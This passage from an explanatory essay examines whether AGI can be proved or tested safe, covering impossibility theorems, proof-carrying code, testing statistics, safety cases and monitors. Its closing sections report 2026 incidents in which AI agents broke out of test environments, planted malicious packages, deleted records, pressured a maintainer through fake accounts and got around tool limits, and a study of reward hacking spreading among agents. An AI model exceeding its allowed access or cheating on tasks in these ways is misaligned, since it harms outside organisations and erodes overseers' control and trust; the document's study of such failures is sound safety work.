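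Korinek and Balwit conclude that a machine can follow only the preferences that a society clearly has. If there were an empty field to flood, all three districts would choose it, and the machine should too. Where people disagree, they must settle the matter through politics or leave some choices to individuals.

Russell prefers to add up how much each outcome matters to each person, which avoids cycles but requires comparing one person's suffering with another's. In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons thought such comparisons were impossible, but Russell expects machines to make reasonable estimates from people's behaviour and perhaps from neuroscience. If East has ten houses and the other districts have a hundred each, the best total may still come from flooding East. That may be the right decision, but ten families would lose their homes because of the machine's action.

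### Many people and many machines

Harriet and Robbie are one person and one machine. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe AI as a matter of delegation and sort it by how many people delegate to how many systems:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | Harriet has a robot | Harriet has a team of robots |
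| **Several people** | A town shares a flood controller | Rival investors use trading programs |

In the simplest case, one powerful system serves one person, or an organisation united enough to count as one person. Critch and Krueger expect this case not to last. If the system serves its user well, other people will want a share in it, its makers may disagree about how to use it, and they will have a reason to sell copies. Other laboratories will try to build their own. Success with one user and one machine can therefore lead quickly to many users and many machines, which nobody designed as a whole. It isn't clear what "aligned" means then, because each machine could be aligned with its own user while their combined effect was something no user wanted.

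Suppose ten investors each have a program that sells if a share falls too far, and each sale lowers the price by 2. The first program sells at 98, the second at 96, and so on down to 80. If the price slips from 100 to 98, the first program sells and lowers the price to 96, which sets off the second. The price ends at 78. Every program did what its owner asked, and anyone who tested the first one alone would have seen only a drop from 98 to 96.

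*TASRA* (2023), a paper by Critch and Russell, describes a roughly similar case from 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. Much of what one trader loses in a crash another gains, so the episode is better evidence of how such failures happen than of how much they hurt outsiders. A similar chain of reactions among the programs that run a power grid could cut off power to a hospital.

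People do sometimes coordinate in time. Critch and Krueger mention the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Countries signed it 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. An AGI market could change much faster than that, so Critch and Krueger recommend working on the many-machine problem before anyone needs the answer.

### Growing dependence

The last danger that Russell raises after "home free" is that people could hand over more and more of the work of running civilisation until they no longer knew how to do it themselves. This could happen without malice or an accident. He takes the idea from E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people rely on a vast machine for everything and slowly forget how it works. In *Human Compatible*, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching to keep civilisation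 going. If machines can do all this work, each person has less reason to spend years learning, and after a generation or two there may be nobody left to teach.

A well-designed machine might refuse to do too much for people because it foresees that they would lose their skills. Russell worries that people find effort tiring and would choose machines that are slightly more helpful. Those machines could do exactly what every user asks and still leave humanity helpless. He thinks the remedy has to be cultural, because each person can reasonably feel that their own skills make no difference.

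*TASRA* tells a longer story about companies that automate their management, then their engineering, and finally most other jobs. Companies that keep human workers can't compete. Life gets better almost everywhere for a while, but the automated companies start trading mainly with one another. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, everyone depends on them too much to switch them off.

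These are stories and predictions, and people already depend on many things they couldn't make or repair, such as antibiotics and the electricity supply. Dependence is not a harm in itself, and much of it falls on users who chose it, but it becomes an external harm when it affects people who had no part in the choice. For example, a patient who had never used an AGI could die if the hospital's system failed and none of the staff remembered how to manage without it. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking people's literacy, numeracy, attention span and physical health so that a widespread decline would be noticed.

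## Can anyone prove that an AGI will never cause harm?

Most of the dangers so far have come from something a developer left out or did not foresee. A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has thought of. For example, people know without trying every pair that adding two numbers in either order gives the same total. If a developer could prove in the same way that an AGI never harms an outsider, the first claim in the perfect-safety assumption would be true, and only the cost would still be in dispute.

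### No program can judge every program

In 1936 Alan Turing asked whether one program could work out, for any program and input, whether that program would eventually halt or run for ever. Running the program doesn't settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year may halt the next day.

Turing proved that no such program exists. If such a program *H* existed, someone could write a program *G* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to predict whether that program halts when given its own text. *G* then runs for ever if *H* predicts halting, and halts if *H* predicts running for ever. When *G* is given its own text, *H*'s prediction is therefore wrong either way.

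Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this result to harm. They suppose that people have already written down a perfect definition of harm, and argue as follows:

1. Suppose there is a perfect safety checker. Given any program and input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input for it.
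3. Build an agent that runs *T* in isolation, where *T* can't affect anything, and then performs a harmful act if *T* halts.
4. This agent does harm exactly when *T* halts, so the checker's report on the agent also settles whether *T* halts.
5. The same trick works for every *T*, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect safety checker.

The proof is sound, and a cleverer checker wouldn't help. But Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, which requires the extra assumption that it can both run any program and carry out a harmful act. If a developer removes the harmful act from the agent in step 3, the agent can still run any program but is harmless.

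A theorem about all programs does not rule out proofs about a particular one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, writes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that a program that plays noughts and crosses is fully verifiable and "in every sense" safe. For the most advanced systems, he expects "safer AI" at best.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricting attention to certain kinds of program doesn't help, because a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take in the state of the world. But people also write noughts-and-crosses programs in general-purpose languages, so the choice of language doesn't make a program impossible to analyse. They also cite "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting, and note that nobody had managed to analyse about 40 candidates with only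 five internal states. In 2024 a group of volunteers settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method for such programs can exist.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems like this one in *Impossibility Results in AI* and found that some were too specific or relied on unstated assumptions. Their table lists Yampolskiy's own claim that AI is uncontrollable as proved only "under degenerate conditions". They still conclude that the limits of deduction rule out a 100% guarantee of security.

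### What a gatekeeper can and cannot confirm

Three papers from 2026 try to extend these limits. The most careful, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), describes an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which reads each one before deciding whether it may run. The gatekeeper must enforce three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden action, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

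If a program performs the forbidden action at step 500, anyone can prove it by running the program for 500 steps. But 500 steps without the action don't prove that the program won't perform it at step 501, and Pérez-Acle shows that no rulebook can provide a proof for every program that obeys the rule. For the other two rules, no rulebook can provide a proof of obedience for every program that obeys, or a proof of disobedience for every program that disobeys.

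One of the paper's examples is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. When Pérez-Acle wrote, mathematicians had found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸ and had no proof.

A programmer can also write a safe program that a particular rulebook can't approve, provided the rulebook never approves unsafe programs. The program searches for a valid certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would be approving an unsafe program, so none exists. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program never performs the forbidden action.

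These results assume that programs can run forever and use unlimited memory. If there is a time limit, the gatekeeper can settle every case by running the program in a sandbox until time is up. In the worst case, a gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than that.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one that the simulations could classify. Programs that are hard to check seem to be rare unless somebody designs them to be that way. This is reassuring about accidents, but not about an AGI that is trying to get past the gatekeeper.

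### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof that a program is safe may not apply after the program changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers an AGI that can run any program and rewrites its own code by some computable rule. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI, which has stopped changing what it computes, can have a lasting certificate of safety.

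That conclusion is too strong. A developer would normally start from a program already known to be safe, and the theorem doesn't show that the question is always undecidable in that case. In the paper's own example, the rule turns every safe program into an unsafe one, so anyone who starts from a safe program and predicts "unsafe" will always be right. Under some other rules, the question is undecidable even when the starting program is safe, but a developer doesn't have to use those rules. The AGI could accept only rewrites that come with a proof of continued safety. It would have to reject some harmless rewrites because nobody could find a proof, but it could keep modifying itself.

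Gumbau Mezquita objects that, under this option, the AGI would have to stop for each check and would be unable to take some safe actions. Both are real drawbacks, but they don't make a proof impossible. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that people can in principle check one fixed, finite machine by going through all its possible states. This is rarely practical, since a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

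### Does complexity set a limit?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, derives a limit on safety verification from how much information a case contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high complexity, because the shortest way to produce them is to list them.

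Hasan combines an AI's input, its output and the rule it must follow into one string, *x*. The paper assumes that a fixed share of long strings obey the rule, and considers a formal system that proves only true statements. For large enough *n*, the system can't prove that *x* both obeys the rule and has a complexity above *n*. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the cases that obey the rule above any given level of complexity.

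This doesn't follow, because a verifier has to prove only that *x* obeys the rule, not anything about complexity. Suppose the input is a million coin tosses and the output must be the word "stop". A checker can read the output and confirm that it complies, however complex the input is. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove that any string's complexity is above a certain limit, and the rule about safety adds nothing to that argument.

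Hasan recommends that the AI attach a proof to each output. That may well be a good idea, but the theorem doesn't support it. An attached proof is still a proof in some formal system, so if Hasan's conclusion were right, it would apply to these proofs too.

### The "Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for behaving well. Yao argues that teaching those rules by example would require examples covering every rule in every context, which developers could produce only if they already had the list.

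But machine learning is useful because it can apply what it has learned to cases nobody listed. It does so imperfectly, which gives Yao reason to doubt that learning alone will produce perfect safety, but doesn't prove it impossible. Developers can also put a fixed limit around a system that learns, so they don't have to rely on learning for everything.

Yao supports the argument with five "pillars". The most dramatic is that safe neural networks take up zero volume in the space of all possible settings, as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so training would almost never produce one. The proof requires that a tiny change can make any safe network unsafe, but that is true only of networks at the edge of being safe.

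Suppose a controller has one adjustable setting, *w*, and counts as safe with a margin to spare if *w* is between 0 and 9. At *w* = 5, any change smaller than 4 leaves it safe. The safe settings fill an interval of length 9, so their volume isn't zero. Yao's experiment doesn't support zero volume either, since 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%, though that is a looser standard than the theorem's. Yao also argues that training paths miss the safe region and that finite data can't lead to it, but both arguments assume the zero-volume result, so they fail too.

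In another argument, Yao counts a system's possible behaviours and assumes that exactly one is safe. A system that answers yes or no in each of 16 situations has 65,536 possible behaviours. If a wrong answer causes harm in only one of those situations, half the behaviours are safe.

Yao's claim that checking can be extremely hard is better supported. One can build a policy that is safe only if a logical formula is true for every combination of its inputs, and nobody knows a method that checks all such formulas quickly. However, the proof covers only error rates below 1 in 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of yes-or-no inputs. With 100 inputs, that is less than about one error in 10³⁰. Yao says that a standard of one failure in a billion is hard to check for sufficiently complex systems, but the range the proof covers shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and with 100 inputs one in a billion is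 far outside it.

Yao only sketches arguments for the remaining two claims, that safety rules contain more information than a network can store and that training for ability works against safety. The paper's one sound result is about the hardest cases, which a developer can try to avoid.

### Programs that come with a proof

An AI developer needs only one program and a proof that it is safe, not a checker that works on every program. Similarly, an engineer can design a safe bridge without a method for judging every possible steel structure.

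In the central argument of his 2024 talk, Russell said that people who work on AI safety fell into a "conceptual trap". They assumed that AI systems simply arrive, like an alien spaceship landing on Earth, and that their job is to make them safe. He wants developers to make AI safe "by construction", from parts they understand and combine in ways they understand. They could then analyse the whole system as engineers analyse a nuclear power plant.

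One way to enforce this is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. It works in three steps:

1. People write a specification, for example that a program never reads files outside one folder.
2. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a formal proof that it meets the specification.
3. The computer checks each line of the proof and runs the program only if the whole proof is valid.

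Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is routine. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People then have to trust the checker, but not the AI that wrote the program and the proof. If the checker and its logic are sound, it will reject any false proof, even one written by a hostile AI.

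This fits Pérez-Acle's results. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Programs that come with proofs form such a list, as long as the gatekeeper doesn't have to admit safe programs that lack proofs. Some operating systems use a similar method for small extension programs called eBPF programs, admitting only those they can prove safe.

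Strict lists can exclude many safe machines, though. Pérez-Acle classified every possible machine of a very simple kind and found that the crudest safety list accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending proof-carrying code to physical machines. It describes a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the proposed scheme, the design program would not produce the virus without a proof that the virus was safe for people. The chips would not run uncertified programs, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would work without a proof of safety. The attackers would therefore have to defeat several independent checks.

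They expect most of the powerful programs in such a world to be ordinary code with proofs rather than neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify easily. AI would discover useful methods and turn them into this code. One substantial program, the operating system core seL4, already has formal proofs, though writing it and the proofs took what they call "gargantuan effort".

Russell also suggests a more limited kind of AI, a formal oracle, that only chooses the next valid step in a proof or calculation. It could never lie, because every answer would follow from the information people had given it. It could still be extremely useful, and Russell sees it as a third option if the world has to choose between shutting AI down and "driving off the cliff". But a true answer can still help someone do harm. If an oracle proved for a quarry owner which of two explosives was more powerful,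 a bomb-maker could use the same proof.

### Three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro, bring these ideas together under the name "guaranteed safe AI". David Dalrymple was at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. A guarantee has three parts, each of which can be weaker or stronger:

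| Part | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it fits the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | A rule in ordinary language that another AI interprets | Formal rules that cover safety comprehensively |
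| Verifier | Shows whether the AI meets the specification in the world model | A standard set of tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

The verifier can put an upper limit on the probability that the AI breaks the specification, rather than prove that it never will. This fits the threshold reading of "safe". The specification should set that limit according to how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

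### A pump that never exceeds its dose

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient a painkiller, and doctors want the amount in the patient's body never to go above 10 milligrams. That limit is the specification. The world model is the assumption that half of the drug in the body leaves each hour.

Let *x* be the amount in the body after the last dose. Each hour an AI planner asks for a new dose, *p*, which can't be negative. A simple controller then gives

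*d* = min(*p*, 10 − *x*/2).

In other words, it gives the dose requested unless that would break the limit, in which case it gives as much as the limit allows. The proof takes two steps:

1. At the start there is no drug in the body, so *x* = 0, which is below 10.
2. If *x* is at most 10 after one dose, the amount after the next is *x*/2 + *d*. Since *d* is at most 10 − *x*/2, the new amount is also at most 10.

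The second step applies again every hour, so the amount never goes above 10. The proof uses no information about the planner, which could be a neural network, an AGI or the agent from Alfonseca and colleagues' argument. Nobody has to predict what the planner will do, because the controller limits every dose.

Now suppose the patient has weak kidneys, so that only a quarter of the drug leaves the body each hour. If the planner keeps asking for as much as it can get, this happens:

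| Hour | Dose (mg) | Amount in the model (mg) | Amount in the patient (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 15.8 |

The amount in the patient rises towards 20 milligrams, twice the limit, even though the proof contains no mistake. If the engineers assumed instead that only a quarter of the drug leaves in an hour, the controller would give at most 2.5 milligrams an hour after the first dose. That would protect this patient, but a patient with healthy kidneys would end up with only about 5 milligrams in the body and might be in pain.

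Other harms are outside the model. A nurse might load the wrong drug, or a second pump might be giving the patient the same drug. An AGI planner with access to the hospital's network could keep every dose within the limit but order so much of the drug that patients in another ward go without. The proof doesn't cover those patients because they aren't in the pump's model.

### Can the model ever be good enough?

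The pump illustrates the main objection to guaranteed safety, that a proof applies to a mathematical description and may not apply to the world. Even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't solve this. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. People could prove that a DNA synthesiser never makes anything on a list of known pathogens, but proving that its products are safe for people would require a model of the human body.

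Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting their hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in the next row. A proof about software usually assumes that this can't happen. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the chips and sensors, and use devices that erase their secret keys if tampered with. This removes some assumptions, but a proof about a chip still assumes that the factory built the chip as described.

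Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. People can include uncertainty in the world model and carry it through to the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the chance of error is one in a million per step, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is only about 37%. If it is one in a billion per step, that chance rises to 99.9%. A developer could honestly claim that the risk of error is below some threshold if someone can justify the error rate per step. Error is certain to be avoided only if that rate is zero.

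Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people's behaviour as a range of possible actions instead of predicting one. The pump's controller already treats its planner this way, since the proof holds for any dose the planner requests. But the wider the range, the more cautious the machine has to be. A driverless car that had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did could hardly move. Their plan for driverless cars also includes monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they don't.

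They also argue that if an AI can make complicated plans reliable enough to endanger humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the system might do. An AI's own model of the world might also be accurate without people being able to read or check it.

Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets people examine them. Better theory has helped in other fields. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a strong argument for trying the approach, although better engineering has not eliminated bridge failures.

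### Red lines instead of "safe"

Even with a perfect model of the world, people would still have to say what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague term because people disagree about some cases. The vagueness is hard to avoid even in their own example of a household robot, whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" without defining harm.

Russell called for AI that is safe by construction, but in the same talk he said that "safe is too general a property to define", because it depends on context and culture. He therefore proposes red lines, which are actions so clearly unacceptable that people can describe them fairly precisely. His examples are an AI system copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on building biological weapons. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross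 these lines. As a backup, each system would have a detector that nobody could remove, and an off-switch for use after a violation.

To stop people from ignoring the rules, Russell would have computer hardware check the proofs and run only programs that have one. No central authority would need to approve programs. He would also like approved software to run only on hardware that does this check, so that people who want the software have a reason to buy that hardware.

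Some red lines are much easier to define than others. For a ban on a system copying itself, engineers could list the computers where its files may exist and prove that its software never sends them anywhere else. A ban on giving advice about weapons is harder to define because a terrorist and a vaccine maker may ask the same question.

Red lines are also a much more modest goal than perfect safety. An AGI that never crossed Russell's three red lines could still cheat a pensioner out of her savings or flood a neighbour's field. Lawmakers could add fraud and flooding to the list, but they would have to define those as well, and the list would still cover only harms someone had thought of.

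### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divide proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. In 2023 they called the last two the "really hard" tasks. The best results they could report were from AI systems that proved 56.5%, and later 82.6%, of the theorems in a standard collection. They expected AI to become good enough at these tasks. By late 2026, AI systems were solving major open problems in mathematics and writing the proofs in a form that computers could check.

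This greatly strengthens the case for trying. Verifying software used to take so much expert work that developers rarely did it outside a few critical systems. If AI can do most of that work, developers could require proofs for things like login systems, medical pumps and DNA synthesisers, where people can already say fairly precisely what must not happen. Such proofs would prevent real harm, including some from AGI.

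Making proofs easier to produce doesn't fix a bad specification. An AI that has to produce a drug pump and a proof that it never delivers more than 10 milligrams could supply a pump that delivers nothing, along with a short, correct proof. People would then have to add that the pump must relieve pain, and decide how much relief is enough and for which patients. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases that one specification permits and another rules out, but someone still has to review those cases and choose between the specifications.

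There is no agreed, exact statement of "this AGI will never harm an outsider", whereas mathematicians usually agree on exactly what a conjecture means before anyone proves it. If people wrote such a statement, a computer could check a proof of it line by line, but not whether the statement left out a harm that someone would later suffer.

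## Can testing show that an AGI will do no harm?

Unlike proof, testing doesn't require a complete definition of harm beforehand. A developer can run an AGI many times and have people judge what it did. But the developer has to infer from those runs how the product will behave in all the others.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a product does harm in a share *p* of trials, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting *n* trials in a row without harm is

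(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

After *n* clean trials, we can ask how large *p* could be before such a record would be surprising. If surprising means that it would happen less than 5% of the time, the limit is the value of *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

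Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The limit never reaches zero, so no amount of testing can show that harm is impossible. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer would then need 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million to show a failure rate below one in a million.

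Software is easier to test than aeroplanes because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A large company can afford to test 3 million short conversations, but long tasks take far more time. If each trial takes 20 hours, 3 million trials take 60 million hours, or 250 days on 10,000 copies running day and night. Showing a rate of harm below one in a billion would take the same 10,000 copies about 685 years.

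### Figures that testing cannot reach

Some industries do aim for one in a billion. Under European and American guidance, each kind of failure that would bring down a large passenger aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Officials based this on the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, roughly a tenth due to the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a target of one in 10 million flight hours for all the systems together and divided it among an assumed 100 kinds of catastrophic failure.

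In 1993 two NASA researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, explained why nobody could confirm a software failure rate as low as one per billion hours by running the software. By the rule of three, confirming it takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 300 years on 1,000 computers running around the clock. They also considered having several teams write separate versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The combined failure rate would be tiny if the versions failed independently, but confirming that they do takes as much testing as confirming the failure rate directly.

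Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record lets us predict. If we start with no opinion about how reliable a program is, and it runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is roughly

*t*/(*t* + *s*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. Anyone who wants more confidence needs some other reason to trust the program, such as knowledge of how it was built.

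Russell has proposed an even stricter standard for AI. In a December 2025 interview, he put the acceptable risk of human extinction at between one in a billion and one in 100 million per year. With eight billion people alive, that is 8 to 80 expected deaths a year, without counting future generations. The standard is not excessive, but no one could confirm by observation that an AI meets it. Supporting even the looser figure would take 300 million years without an extinction, and testing many copies of the AI at once would not shorten that time, because there is only one world to test on. Any estimate of the risk therefore has to come from an argument about how extinction might happen.

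### Why real use differs from the test

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are representative of the tasks the product will meet in use. Suppose one task in 100,000 puts an AGI in an unusual situation in which it does harm half the time. Its real harm rate is five in a million. If the test designers never thought of that situation, the product can pass 3 million trials, and the rule will give an upper limit of one in a million, a fifth of the real rate. Running more of the same trials would lower the limit further, but the real rate would stay the same.

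People who want to do harm make the sample even less representative. If only one random request in a billion gets past an AGI's refusals, an attacker can still search for that request and, once they find it, use it repeatedly.

Testers also have to notice the failures. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that testers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. If the judges catch only a fraction *d* of the harms, the limit becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). If they catch one harm in ten, a one-in-a-million limit requires 30 million trials instead of 3 million. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a computer can detect when a model uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes, but a model may find others.

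The last assumption is that trials are independent, which may fail when AI agents work together. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task, such as running programs or sending messages.) *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted then cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have had little warning of this. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% of agents still cheated.

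### How other industries live with risk

No industry waits for a product to be harmless before putting it to use. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of about one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of running a reactor. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors only just met it, there would be a case somewhere about every 25 years. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public, and one in a million as broadly acceptable. If the risk is between those two levels, a company has to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth.

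The ISO/IEC guide applies the same idea to ordinary products. Designers identify the hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and then check whether the remaining risk is tolerable. They should change the design first, add guards second and rely on warnings last. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets out a similar process for high-risk systems and requires developers to test them against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The measures and thresholds have to suit the system's intended purpose, but an AGI has no single purpose.

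Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents too rare to observe by calculating it from failures that are common enough to measure. Suppose a power station loses its outside electricity once every ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If those failures are independent, the station loses all its power on average once every 100,000 years. A calculation that assumed independence would have badly underestimated the risk at Fukushima, where the 2011 tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once.

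A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Each platform's operator has to explain why it is safe and state the assumptions behind that explanation, and a regulator can then look for weak points.

For an AI agent that writes software inside a company, a very simplified safety case might claim that it will almost never damage anyone else's computers. The argument could rest on three measurements:

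| Barrier | How often it fails | Clean trials needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't attempt an attack | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 |
| The network stops an attempt from getting out | 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 |
| A monitor catches the attempt | 1 in 100 attempts | 300 |

Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate of one harmful attack in a billion tasks, and it takes 33,300 trials to support instead of 3 billion. Combining rates this way is the main thing a safety case adds to testing, but it is valid only if the barriers fail independently. If the reasoning that leads the agent to attack also gets past the monitor half the time, the risk is 50 times higher. If someone has also left the network open by mistake, the risk rises to one in 20,000 tasks.

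AI companies have begun to publish arguments of this kind. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released a pilot report arguing that its models as of that summer posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report's scope was narrow and excluded, for example, cases in which people deliberately use a model to do harm. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that report and a later one on Claude Opus 4.6. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

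### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, several developers found that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during safety tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret piece of data on a simulated network. These exercises measure how well a model can hack, so testers switch off the safeguards that would normally make it refuse.

In the first case, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

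Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. In September Anthropic published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four cases involved seven runs, each with between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work:

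| Model | Runs | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The model put a malicious package on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. |
| Internal research model | 1 | The model broke into another organisation's system and stopped once it recognised that the system was real. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The model mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. |
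| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information. |

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, ran one exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, counts 19 separate actions by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating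 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm. Anthropic also judged the behaviour severe, Arghire reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

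Claude has also sometimes overstepped outside the hacking exercises, when nobody had asked it to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on someone else's server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reaching data behind a fee or an access control, and getting around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world effect.

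These incidents refute the idea that today's leading developers can already build a capable model that won't harm outsiders, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. No number of test runs without harm could have proved it true. The incidents are not evidence about a finished AGI with all its safeguards on.

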